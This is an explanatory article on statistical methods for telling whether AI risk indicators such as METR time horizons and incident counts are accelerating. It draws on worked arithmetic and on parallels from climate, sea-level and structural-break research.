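# Detecting acceleration in AI risk indicators

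## What acceleration means and which AI indicators it is read from

An AI risk indicator is a number that people record repeatedly because they think it tracks a danger from artificial intelligence. Examples include the best score that any model has reached on a test of hacking skill, the monthly count of harmful incidents in a public database, and the number of people who use a chatbot each week. Governments, AI companies and outside researchers watch these numbers for early signs of trouble. They mostly look at how high a number is, but sometimes they also ask whether it is rising faster than before. This is harder to tell because random variation, late reports and changes in what people count can all make a steady trend seem to be accelerating.

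Since 2026, at least one safety rule has depended on whether AI progress is accelerating. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold that applies once AI progress runs at twice its fastest sustained earlier pace and AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains the speedup. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had probably already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and drew on METR's investigation of Anthropic.

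### Level, growth rate and scale

The level of an indicator is its value at one time. Its growth rate is how fast that value changes, in units per year or per cent per period. Acceleration is a rise in the growth rate. The table gives invented counts of reports to an imaginary incident desk.

| Month | Reports | Added since the month before | Multiple of the month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | – |
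| 2 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | 20 | 2 |
| 4 | 80 | 40 | 2 |
| 5 | 240 | 160 | 3 |
| 6 | 720 | 480 | 3 |

The series accelerates from the start if growth is measured by the amount added each month, which rises from 10 reports to 20 and then 40. If growth is measured by the monthly multiple, the series doesn't accelerate until month 5, when the multiple rises from two to three. Both readings are correct. The first uses an ordinary scale, where equal distances stand for equal quantities, and the second uses a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios. On a logarithmic chart, the step from 10 to 20 therefore takes up as much space as the step from 40 to 80.

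A quantity that starts at y₀ and doubles every T months reaches y = y₀ × 2^(t/T) after t months. Its growth in units per month is about 0.69 × y/T, which rises as y rises. Its logarithm to base 2 is log₂ y₀ + t/T, a straight line with slope 1/T. Steady doubling is therefore acceleration only on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale, acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter, as it does in the table, where it drops from a month to about 19 days.

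An indicator can also accelerate on one of the two scales and decelerate on the other, so a claim that it is accelerating is ambiguous unless it specifies the scale. For example, if a desk receives 10, 20, 35 and then 55 reports in successive months, the monthly increase grows (10, 15, 20) while the ratio of each month to the last shrinks (2, 1.75, 1.57).

A dispute over METR's best-known series shows how the choice of scale and curve can change the conclusion. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons and reports a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) took METR's figures for 15 frontier models and fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons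 in ordinary units of time. On that fit, growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and then began slowing towards a plateau.

Much of the difference between the fits comes from how each measures error. When horizons are fitted in minutes, a factor-of-two error on GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes counts no more than a 3 per cent error on the newest model in the set, at 173 minutes, so the recent points largely determine the curve. On a logarithmic scale, a factor-of-two error counts the same for every model.

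Ge and colleagues offered the plateau as a plausible alternative and made no firm forecast. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its turning point, here around June 2025. METR's estimates were near 100 minutes at that time, so the implied ceiling was somewhere above three hours. Eleven days after the date on their preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR had warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data produce very different ceilings.

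Converting between indicators raises the same issue. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. It finds that a model's time horizon in minutes is roughly exp(3.69 × C − 4.58), where C is the score. Frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year, which multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 every year. The same models therefore show steady progress when plotted by score and acceleration when plotted by time horizon in hours.

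Even on a logarithmic scale, equal steps may not be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are of nearly equal difficulty for AI. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If a line of models improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would grow faster through the easier range, and even an accurate chart would show a temporary acceleration caused by the scale.

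### Why speed matters for warning time

Suppose a government wants a rule in force before models reach a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, and the best model is now at 16 hours. That tenfold rise takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 doublings, so the government has about 23 months if the doubling time is seven months, but only 13 if it is four. If officials plan on the slower pace while the faster one holds, they have ten months less than they expect, even if they measured the current level correctly.

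An error in the level matters less here. If the true horizon is 12 hours when the estimate is 16, the difference is 0.4 of a doubling, or three months of progress at the slower pace and under two at the faster. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, recommends watching the slope of the curve more than the current point on it, and the arithmetic supports that advice for a distant target. The advice is weaker for a target one doubling away, because if the true level is twice the estimate, the target has already been reached.

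In January 2026 Cotra predicted a frontier time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The earlier growth rate implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised the figure to allow for a possible speed-up. By early March Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast was too low. Ten more months of growth from 12 hours would give about 32 hours at a seven-month doubling time and 68 hours at a four-month doubling time.

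Another advantage of growth rates is that some errors cancel out. If every measurement is too high by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart shifts upward but keeps its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The time horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

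Measurement errors that change over time do not cancel out of a growth rate. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. Incident databases have the same problem. A database that catches a tenth of all incidents every year gives the right growth rate, but if it catches a fifth the next year, its count will double even if the true number of incidents stays the same.

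### Four families of indicator

Which parts of a measurement can drift depends on how people produce it. For capability benchmarks, researchers run a model on a fixed set of tasks and score its successes. Incident counts come from editors and volunteers who read news stories and submissions, decide which ones describe harm involving AI, and enter those in a database. Misuse reports come from AI companies, security firms and public agencies that publish the cases of fraud, hacking or other abuse they have caught, so the totals depend on how hard they looked. Adoption figures come from surveys of people and firms and from companies' statements about users and revenue.

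A leading indicator changes before the harm it warns of, and a lagging indicator changes after it. Benchmarks lead because a model must have a dangerous ability before anyone can misuse it. Incident counts lag because they record harm that has already happened. Misuse reports lag the misuse they describe, though a wave of petty fraud may precede more serious misuse. Adoption usually leads, since more use creates more opportunities for accidents. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* argues that time horizons are a leading indicator because much of AI research is software engineering, so gains in that skill can speed up later progress in everything else.

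*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building dashboards of leading indicators that go beyond computing power and benchmark scores. Its candidates include the share of research-engineering tasks that AI agents complete and how much autonomous agents are already used in safety-relevant work. It concedes that many of the most informative figures, such as the share of a laboratory's code that agents write, are proprietary.

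Leading indicators also have delays. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, publishes results only for public models, and skips some; in May 2026 its page had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. Inferring harm from a score is also always partly conjecture, whereas an incident has already happened. But incident records have problems that waiting longer won't fix. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that the databases are unrepresentative and that past cases are a poor guide to events without precedent.

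### When the level is the better guide

Even one mass-casualty attack with an engineered pathogen would be too many, so nobody should wait to learn whether such attacks are accelerating. A series of zeros also can't show acceleration, because it has no percentage growth rate and can't be plotted on a logarithmic chart. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts the historical rate of successful sophisticated biological attacks at effectively zero, so there is no record of outcomes to check experts' estimates against.

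The level is also what matters when a capability is either present or absent. The same paper proposes a tripwire for hacking based on TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Until April 2026, no model had completed all 32 steps. Then GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The tripwire fires when the completion rate is distinguishable from zero, however fast models approached that point.

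To guard against flukes, the rule requires the lower end of an exact confidence interval to exceed zero. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because one success in ten attempts is enough to satisfy it. The paper's stricter conditions are more effective, requiring testers to fix the number of attempts and the computing budget in advance, since a model that fails every time on a small budget may succeed on a larger one.

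Company safety policies mostly use levels too, but speed matters indirectly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's plan for an "alert threshold", which flags that a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next round of tests. The faster the capability grows, the further below that level the alert must be set. With tests every six months, an ability that doubles every seven months grows 1.8-fold between rounds, and one that doubles every four months grows 2.8-fold, so an alert designed for the slower pace would come too late at the faster one.

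The third case is a series at its ceiling. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, top models score about 93 per cent, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* excludes it as a risk indicator for that reason. Scores near 100 can barely rise, so their growth rate falls toward zero however much the models improve. The high score still shows that models can do these exercises, but the flat slope doesn't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. METR's time horizons have a softer ceiling. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few tasks that long. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

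### Noise, false alarms and delay

Noise is variation in a series that comes from something other than the risk it tracks, such as a lucky run on a handful of tasks or a month when reporters were busy with an election. It affects estimates of acceleration more than estimates of level. Estimating a growth rate takes two measurements, and the estimate includes the errors of both. Estimating acceleration takes at least three, and if their errors are independent and of the same typical size, an estimate from three is about two and a half times as noisy as a single measurement.

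A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. The method used to calculate a 95 per cent interval produces a range containing the true value 95 times out of 100, if its assumptions hold. METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023 has an interval from 107 to 161 days. Its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which is near the upper limit of what the task set can measure, has an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

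A false alarm is a signal of change when the underlying trend has not changed. Detection delay is the time between a real change and its detection. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measured both on artificial data, where the right answer was known. Its procedure fits a trend line that may change slope once, and signals an acceleration if the slope after the change exceeds the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, and with every simulated model speeding up, the procedure detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made the delay about four times as long. When the data contained no acceleration, the procedure still signalled one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the record.

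Requiring a larger ratio before signalling would reduce false alarms, but it would also lengthen delays and miss more changes. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a change that really occurred. Power rises with the size of the change and the number of observations, and it falls with noise. METR's first suggestion that progress had sped up in 2024 rested on six data points, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, and with so few a test can easily miss a real speed-up. A false-alarm rate of 38 per cent may be tolerable when an alarm takes an analyst a week to check, but it is far too high for a rule that halts the release of a model.

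## How much data a change in trend requires

An analyst who knows roughly how noisy an indicator is can calculate, before collecting any data, how long it will take to detect a change in trend of a given size. The same calculation shows how much longer it takes to reliably measure an acceleration than a growth rate or a level.

### Levels, slopes and accelerations

On a hypothetical capability index, a new frontier model receives a score every 1.5 months. Chance typically moves each score 2 points off the underlying trend (the standard deviation, s). The average level is the easiest quantity to estimate. Its standard error, the typical size of the error in the estimate, is s/√n for n scores, or 1 point after four models.

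To estimate the growth rate, the analyst fits a straight line by least squares, which makes the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. For n points spaced a time d apart, the variance of the slope (the square of its standard error) is

Var(slope) = 12s² / (d² n(n² − 1))

The estimated variance of the slope is s² divided by the sum of the squared distances between each date and the middle of the record. A longer record helps because it adds points and places them further from the middle, where they have more influence on the slope.

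To estimate acceleration, the analyst fits a curve, y = a + bt + qt², whose slope rises by 2q every year. The variance of q is

Var(q) = 180s² / (d⁴ n(n² − 1)(n² − 4))

This is very large in a short record, because a straight line can follow a gentle curve closely. The information about q comes only from the curve's small departures from that line, above it at the ends and below it in the middle. With s = 2 points and d = 0.125 years, the standard errors are as follows.

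| Models | Months of releases | Average level (points) | Slope (points a year) | Acceleration, 2q (points a year, per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 128 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 12 | 18 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.4 |

Suppose progress jumps from 15 points a year to 30, and the analyst knows the old pace and the date of the jump. After four models on the new trend, the true change of 15 points a year is 2.1 times the standard error. The estimated change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the usual test at 95 per cent confidence, and random error will push it below that threshold almost half the time. After six models, the chance of detection is about 98 per cent, or about 91 per cent if the old pace is itself estimated from eight earlier models. A jump of this size should therefore show within six to twelve months, though having to search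 for its date would raise the threshold.

A gradual change takes longer to detect. If the slope instead climbs steadily by 15 points a year each year, it also goes from 15 to 30 in the first year. But the standard error of the estimated acceleration after that year is 20, larger than the acceleration. The ratio of the acceleration to its standard error reaches 2.1 only after 18 months, three times as long as for the jump, and 4.4 after two years.

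Doubling the length of the record at the same spacing divides the standard error of the slope by about 2.8 and that of the acceleration by about 5.7. Testing twice as many models in the same period divides both by only about 1.4. If better testing halved the noise to 1 point, both standard errors would halve, but measuring acceleration as precisely as two years of data do now would still take about 18 months.

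### Counts of incidents

Counts are noisy even when recorded without mistakes. If incidents are independent random events, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. If the average is 100 reports a year, the annual count will typically fall between 90 and 110. The logarithm of a Poisson count N has a variance of about 1/N, so small counts are proportionally much noisier than large ones.

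Suppose a desk receives N₁, N₂ and N₃ reports in three successive years. The reports multiply by N₂/N₁ and then by N₃/N₂, and the logarithm of the second multiple divided by the first measures the acceleration:

Change in log growth = ln(N₁N₃ / N₂²), with variance 1/N₁ + 4/N₂ + 1/N₃

The middle count has a weight of four because it enters both multiples. If it is too high by chance, the first multiple is too high and the second too low.

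Counts of 20, 30 and 60 are too small to establish acceleration, even though reports grow by half and then double. The change in log growth is 0.29, but its standard error is 0.45, so z is about 0.6. The second growth multiple could be from about half to three times the first. With counts of 200, 300 and 600, the multiples are the same, but the standard error falls to 0.14 and z rises to about 2.0, just enough to pass the test.

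The small counts show that reports grew from 20 to 60 (z = 4.3), but they don't show that growth sped up. A direct test of whether the two years' growth rates differ gives a z of only 0.6, which isn't statistically significant. A common mistake is to test each year's growth separately. This can wrongly suggest that growth sped up, because the rise from 20 to 30 isn't significant (z = 1.4) and the rise from 30 to 60 is (z = 3.1). Each of those tests only checks whether reports increased that year.

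Incident reports are rarely independent. One fraud campaign can produce dozens of reports, and one widely read news story can prompt people to submit others like it. Counts therefore vary more than a Poisson process would produce, which is called overdispersion. If every underlying event leads to exactly three reports, for example, then 600 reports hold as much information as 200 independent events, and the variance is three times the Poisson value. The standard error grows by a factor of √3, and z for the counts of 200, 300 and 600 drops from 2.0 to about 1.2. The desk would need counts of 600, 900 and 1,800 to bring z back to 2.0.

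The desk can't tell from three yearly totals how overdispersed the reports are. It needs finer data, such as weekly counts from a period of steady trend, so that it can compare their variance with their average. Public health agencies have the same difficulty with disease counts, and many of their alarm rules allow for it.

### Correlated errors

The formulas also assume that each error is independent of the one before. In many series a high value tends to follow another high value even when the trend hasn't changed, a pattern called autocorrelation. The simplest model of it, a first-order autoregression or AR(1), makes each error equal to a fraction φ of the previous one plus fresh noise. A long record of n such points contains about as much information as

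n × (1 − φ)/(1 + φ)

independent ones. Haigh, Wahl and colleagues (2014), in *Timescales for detecting a significant acceleration in sea level rise*, estimated φ at 0.60 for the global sea-level record from 1880 to 2009. Its 130 yearly values are therefore worth about 32 independent ones, and an analyst who ignored this would report standard errors half as large as they should be.

AI capability scores are likely to be autocorrelated, because a company may release several models built on the same base, and a benchmark that happens to suit the first will probably suit the rest. If φ were 0.5, the 16 models in the table above would count as roughly five independent ones.

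Even an AR(1) model can understate uncertainty. Bos, Williams and colleagues (2014) found in *The effect of temporal correlated noise on the sea level rate and acceleration uncertainty* that it works for yearly tide-gauge data but understates the uncertainty of the rate in monthly and satellite data by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5, and sometimes 2. The results for acceleration were similar. In 13 to 17 per cent of the tide-gauge records, they also found a random walk, in which errors accumulate from one measurement to the next. This increased the uncertainty of the rate by a further factor of three on average.

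Some errors don't show up in the scatter around a fitted line. If an instrument drifts steadily, the slope of the line changes, but the points lie as close to it as before. Gobron, Hohensinn and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for trend uncertainty assessment in climate data records*, therefore argue that analysts should estimate a trend's uncertainty from what they know about the instrument as well as from the scatter. The same applies to AI indicators, since nobody could have predicted from the scatter of METR's old estimates how far its new task set would shift the doubling time.

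### The dispute over faster warming

Climate scientists have argued for years about whether global warming has accelerated since the 1970s. They still disagree, even though they have better data than people who track AI, with several independent temperature records that go back more than a century.

Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, fitted trend lines to four global temperature records that ran to 2023. They let the slope change at any date and modelled the noise as autocorrelated, using an AR(1) process. They found a change in the 1960s or 1970s in all four records, and no later change in any of them. When they instead treated the errors in one record, HadCRUT, as independent, they found further changes in 2000 and 2012, but the residuals were so strongly autocorrelated that the fit was invalid.

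In the HadCRUT temperature record since 1970, the largest apparent change in slope came in 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53 per cent, from 0.019°C to 0.029°C a year. The standard error of the difference was 0.0065°C a year, so z was 1.53, below the 2.01 required to detect a change at a date known in advance. Because the team had searched for the date, the threshold was 3.11, and the warming rate would have had to rise by 107 per cent to pass it.

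The slope formula shows why such a large rise could go undetected. Yearly temperatures scatter around the trend by about 0.1°C. With the 54 years of data from 1970 to 2023, the standard error of the estimated warming rate is only about 4 per cent of the rate itself. With only the 11 years after 2012, it is nearly half the rate. Beaulieu and colleagues reduced the error somewhat by requiring the two trend lines to meet in 2012, but a rise was still hard to detect.

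They also calculated the smallest rise researchers could detect, depending on when the rise began and how long the researchers waited.

| Start of faster warming | Smallest detectable rise, data to 2024 | Smallest detectable rise, data to 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 84% | 39% |
| 2015 | 133% | – |

If the rate of warming rose by about 35 per cent around 2010, the change would become detectable only around 2035. The temperature in 2023 was above the 99th percentile of what the earlier trend predicted, but a single year provides little evidence about the slope.

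Foster and Rahmstorf got a different answer in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly* (March 2026) by reducing the noise. El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific), volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle each move global temperature for a few years, and scientists measure each one separately. Foster and Rahmstorf estimated how temperature responds to each factor, allowing for a delay, and subtracted those effects from five temperature records. They then ran two tests on the data since 1970. The first fitted a curve. The second, like the test Beaulieu and colleagues used, fitted a line whose slope changes once, at an unknown date.

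Neither test reached 95 per cent confidence on the unadjusted data, even with 2024 added. On the adjusted data, the curve showed acceleration with more than 98 per cent confidence in all five records, and the other test found a change of slope in 2013 or 2014 with more than 99 per cent confidence. Without the record-hot years of 2023 and 2024, the change of slope still reached 95 per cent confidence in two of the five records.

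The later result is consistent with the earlier test. In HadCRUT, Foster and Rahmstorf put the recent rate at 0.34°C a decade, against about 0.2°C before, a rise of about 70 per cent. That is less than the 107 per cent rise needed for detection in the unadjusted record, so the 2024 study could easily have missed a real acceleration of this size. Beaulieu and colleagues had said this could happen, and pointed out that including El Niño in the model would allow earlier detection.

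The adjustment adds its own uncertainty, however. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) called the methods generally sound but objected that the tests treat the adjusted data as if natural variation had been removed exactly. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that some of the El Niño warming of 2023 and 2024 may remain in the data. If it does, the true confidence is lower than 98 or 99 per cent. Richardson, whose 2022 study they cite, had also argued that the usual error ranges were too narrow, and expected robust detection only from about 2026. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, was still unsure about the acceleration when Live Science interviewed him for *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

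The size of the acceleration is less certain than its existence. The fitted curves put the current warming rate at 0.25 to 0.29°C a decade, while the lines with a change of slope put it at 0.34 to 0.42°C. Foster and Rahmstorf note that the two models can't both be right. Each test only rejects a steady trend and doesn't confirm the shape that replaces it. They prefer the higher figures, which agree better with simple ten-year trends. This disagreement matters more for projecting the series forward than whether confidence in the acceleration is 95 or 99 per cent.

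### Sea level

An acceleration in sea level can take decades longer to detect than a steady rise. In *Detection time for global and regional sea level trends and accelerations* (2014), Jordà generated 500 artificial century-long series from each sea-level record by keeping the strength of its natural cycles and scrambling their timing. He added a known trend to each series and recorded how many years of data it took to estimate that trend to within 20 per cent. For global sea level, a steady rise of 5 millimetres a year took between 5 and 15 years, depending on which record the series were based on. An acceleration that produced the same total rise over a century took between 45 and 85 years, because it adds very little in its early decades.

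These figures depend on an estimate of the noise in the series, which can be badly wrong if the record is short. When Jordà estimated natural variation from 20 years of satellite data, a local sea-level trend of 2 millimetres a year took about 18 years to detect, averaged over the world's oceans. With 55 years of output from an ocean model, the average rose to 59 years. Swings lasting decades look like part of the trend in a 20-year record, so an analyst who removes the trend also removes them and underestimates the noise. Most AI indicators have existed for only a few years, so their standard errors could be too small for the same reason.

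Haigh and colleagues tested when an acceleration in sea level rise would become detectable. They extended 12 historical records to 2100 along four paths, ending in rises of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres, and added 10,000 series of random noise to each. At individual tide gauges, a significant acceleration consistently appeared only in the 2020s on the two steepest paths and in the 2030s on the other two. Even on the high paths, then, the records would not yet have consistently shown a significant acceleration, which undercuts other researchers' argument that the high projections must be wrong because the records showed no sufficient acceleration.

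The length of the window also made a large difference. Many earlier studies compared the rate of rise in successive windows of 10 to 20 years. On the lowest path, researchers using 10-year windows would probably not find an unprecedented rate in any of the 12 records before 2100. With 40-year windows, they would find one in the global record by the late 2010s or early 2020s. If errors are independent, a slope from 40 points has about one-eighth the standard error of a slope from 10. But longer windows also mix more of the old pace with the new, so they aren't always better. In most of the records, 40 years worked better than 50.

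Satellite measurements have since provided a real test. *The rate of global sea level rise doubled during the past three decades* (Hamlington, Bellas-Manley and colleagues, 2024) fitted a curve to measurements from 1993 to 2023. Without removing any natural variation, it found an acceleration of 0.08 millimetres a year per year, with a 90 per cent interval of plus or minus 0.06. The rate of rise had increased from about 2.1 to 4.5 millimetres a year. When the record was cut off at the end of 2017, the interval was plus or minus 0.09, as large as the estimate itself. By the formula for q, lengthening the record from 25 years to 31 should shrink 0.09 to about 0.05. The actual figure of 0.06 is close. Some shortfall is natural because the errors include instrument drift, which doesn't average out like random noise.

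Nerem, Beckley and colleagues (2018), in *Climate-change–driven accelerated sea-level rise detected in the altimeter era*, detected the acceleration in sea-level rise with only 25 years of satellite data by correcting for known disturbances. The uncorrected estimate was 0.097 millimetres per year per year. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had lowered sea level just before the record began, and correcting for the recovery raised the estimate to 0.117. Correcting for El Niño as well lowered it to 0.084, more than three times its standard error of 0.025. That error included allowances for both corrections, instrument drift and slow natural swings. An analyst who chose corrections after seeing the results could have applied only the first and reported an acceleration almost 40 per cent higher.

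## Testing for a break in a trend

Analysts usually look for an acceleration by fitting a trend line whose slope can change. Both teams in the dispute over whether global warming has accelerated did this. Beaulieu and colleagues searched for the date of the change, so they required a larger change in slope before counting it as an acceleration. Without this adjustment, a test will detect many accelerations that never happened.

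### One line or two

Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes segmented regression as fitting two or more straight lines that meet at unknown points, the breakpoints. With one breakpoint, the analyst compares two models of an indicator y at time t:

One line: y = a + bt

Two joined lines: y = a + bt + c(t − τ)₊

The term (t − τ)₊ is zero before the breakpoint τ and equals the time since τ afterwards. The slope is therefore b before the breakpoint and b + c after it, and the slope ratio is (b + c)/b. If y is a logarithm, a slope ratio of 2 means the doubling time has halved.

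To estimate τ, a computer tries each candidate date in turn, fits the two joined lines by least squares, and adds up the squared misses. The date with the smallest sum becomes the estimated breakpoint. The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, since c can be zero, so the analyst has to ask whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. The usual measure is

F = [(RSS₁ − RSS₂)/q] / [RSS₂/(n − k)]

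where RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared misses for one line and for two, q is the number of coefficients under test, n is the number of observations, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. Suppose a bend at a given date lowers the sum for 16 models from 80 to 56. Then F = 24/(56/13), or about 5.6. If the analyst fixed the date beforehand, for reasons unrelated to the data, the standard threshold at the 5 per cent level is about 4.7 and the bend passes. This is a Chow test, as *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains.

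### A jump that looks like a bend

An indicator can also jump once and then continue at its old rate. A new training technique might lift every later model by the same amount, or an incident database might add a large news source. When there is little data after the jump, two joined lines fit the jump almost as well as they would fit a real change in slope.

In this example, an index has long risen by 2 points with each new model. One model then scores 6 points above that trend, and later models stay 6 points above it, still gaining 2 points each. The table shows the result of fitting two joined lines to these scores when the old trend is known and the data have no noise.

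| Models since the jump | Fitted new slope (points per model) | Slope ratio | Sum of squared misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 15 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 32 |

After two models, progress appears to have sped up 2.5-fold, although the true slope never changed. The bent line is within 2 points of every score. If chance typically moves scores by 2 points, each score already adds about 4 to the sum of squared errors, so the extra 6 from the bend is hardly noticeable. After eight models, the bend adds 32 and fits visibly badly. An alarm set at a slope ratio of 2 would sound after the second model and stop after the third.

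The mistake matters most for forecasts. The bent line fitted after two models would put the index 37 points above the old trend ten models later, when the index would actually still be 6 points above it.

Health statisticians face this problem whenever they change how they classify deaths. In 1999 the United States adopted a new edition of the international classification, which attributed about 20 per cent more deaths to septicaemia (blood poisoning). Chen, Zeichner and colleagues, in *The Joinpoint-Jump and Joinpoint-Comparability Ratio Model for Trend Analysis*, fitted joined lines to the septicaemia death rate and found growth of 9.95 per cent a year between 1996 and 2000. When they added a jump to the model at the date of the switch, estimated growth in the late 1990s fell to 1.7 per cent a year.

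They could check the size of the jump because officials had classified the 1996 deaths under both editions. The new count was 1.19 times the old, close to the model's estimate of 1.25. Using the measured ratio instead of the estimate gave growth of 2.8 per cent a year.

An unmodelled jump can also hide a real change in slope. The same switch reduced recorded melanoma deaths by about 3 per cent. Chen and colleagues found a flat trend from 1992 to 2014 when they ignored the switch. After correcting for it with the measured ratio, they found a rise of 0.3 per cent a year until 2010 and then a fall of 1.4 per cent a year.

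Fitting a jump and a bend together works badly when the two are close in time. The US National Cancer Institute's *Jump Model and Comparability Ratio Model*, a guide to its trend software, gives the example of deaths from mouth and throat cancer among white men. The model estimated that a new classification had cut the count by 12 per cent, but classifying the same deaths under both the old and new systems showed a cut of only 4 per cent. The model offset the excess by fitting a rise in deaths from 1997 to 2002 that the institute considers spurious. The guide also warns against placing a jump near either end of a series, but an analyst watching for new acceleration has to look at the most recent end.

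The benchmark equivalent of double classification is running old models on the new version of the test. METR did this in January 2026, but no single ratio could link its two series, because the estimates for GPT-4 fell while the estimate for GPT-5 rose. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes judging whether a model breaks the trend by comparing its score with that of the same company's previous frontier model. One such comparison can't distinguish a jump from a steeper slope, and analysts disagree about which of the two describes Anthropic's recent progress.

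### The cost of searching for the date

An analyst who runs 20 independent tests for a break, each at the 5 per cent level, has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates in one series share most of their data, so the chance rises more slowly as more dates are tested, but it still rises a great deal.

Economists had suggested that growth in American output changed course at some point after the war, perhaps with the oil shock of 1973. In *Searching for a Break in GNP*, Christiano (1988) measured how searching the data for the break date affects the test. Christiano generated 1,000 artificial series of 158 quarters, all with an unbroken trend, and picked the date with the largest F statistic in each. That statistic exceeded the textbook threshold of 3.1 in 98 per cent of the series.

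Part of this came from autocorrelation and the limited length of the record, which raised the correct threshold to about 5.5 even for a break date fixed in advance near the middle. With thresholds corrected for both, searching for the break date still produced false alarms in about 70 per cent of the series. Christiano had to raise the threshold to 10.2 to bring the rate down to 5 per cent. The largest F in the real data was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. The textbook probability of an F that large arising by chance was 0.3 per cent, but allowing for the search raised it to over 40 per cent.

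Searching a narrower range of dates helps, but it can still leave many false alarms. When Christiano considered only dates from 1973 to 1978, a nominal 5 per cent test gave false alarms about 20 per cent of the time. People also search informally, for example when they test for a break in AI progress in 2024 because the chart seems to bend there or because a colleague suggested the date. No formula can fully correct for this informal searching.

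The standard test for a break at an unknown date is the sup-F test. It takes the largest F statistic over all permitted break dates and compares it with the largest F statistics found in series without a break. Donald Andrews published a table of thresholds for such tests in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected one set of these thresholds, which gave false alarms about 8.4 per cent of the time instead of the intended 5 per cent.

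Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, advise analysts to compute their own thresholds by bootstrapping, even where tables exist. The analyst fits a single unbroken line to the data and multiplies the gap between each data point and the line by a random number, such as plus or minus one. The analyst then adds the altered gaps back to the line, which gives an artificial series with no break, and records the largest F for that series. After 400 to 1,000 repetitions, the threshold is the value that only 5 per cent of the recorded F values exceed.

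The test needs enough observations on both sides of a break, so analysts usually don't search for breaks in the first or last 15 per cent of the record. This makes it a poor early-warning tool. In a five-year record, it cannot detect a change that began in the last nine months.

Davies' test replaces the simulation with a formula. It computes z for the change in slope at every candidate date and takes the largest, M. It also adds up how much z moves from each date to the next, V. For a rise in slope, the probability of a value as large as M by chance is at most about

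Φ(−M) + V × exp(−M²/2)/√(8π)

where Φ(−M) is the ordinary probability for a single test. *Large Magellanic Cloud Near-Infrared Synoptic Survey. III* (2016) uses the test to look for a bend in the relation between the brightness and the period of pulsating stars. The second term is the charge for searching. If z barely changes from date to date, the analyst has in effect run one test, and the charge is small. With M = 2 and V = 4, the probability rises from about 2 per cent to about 13.

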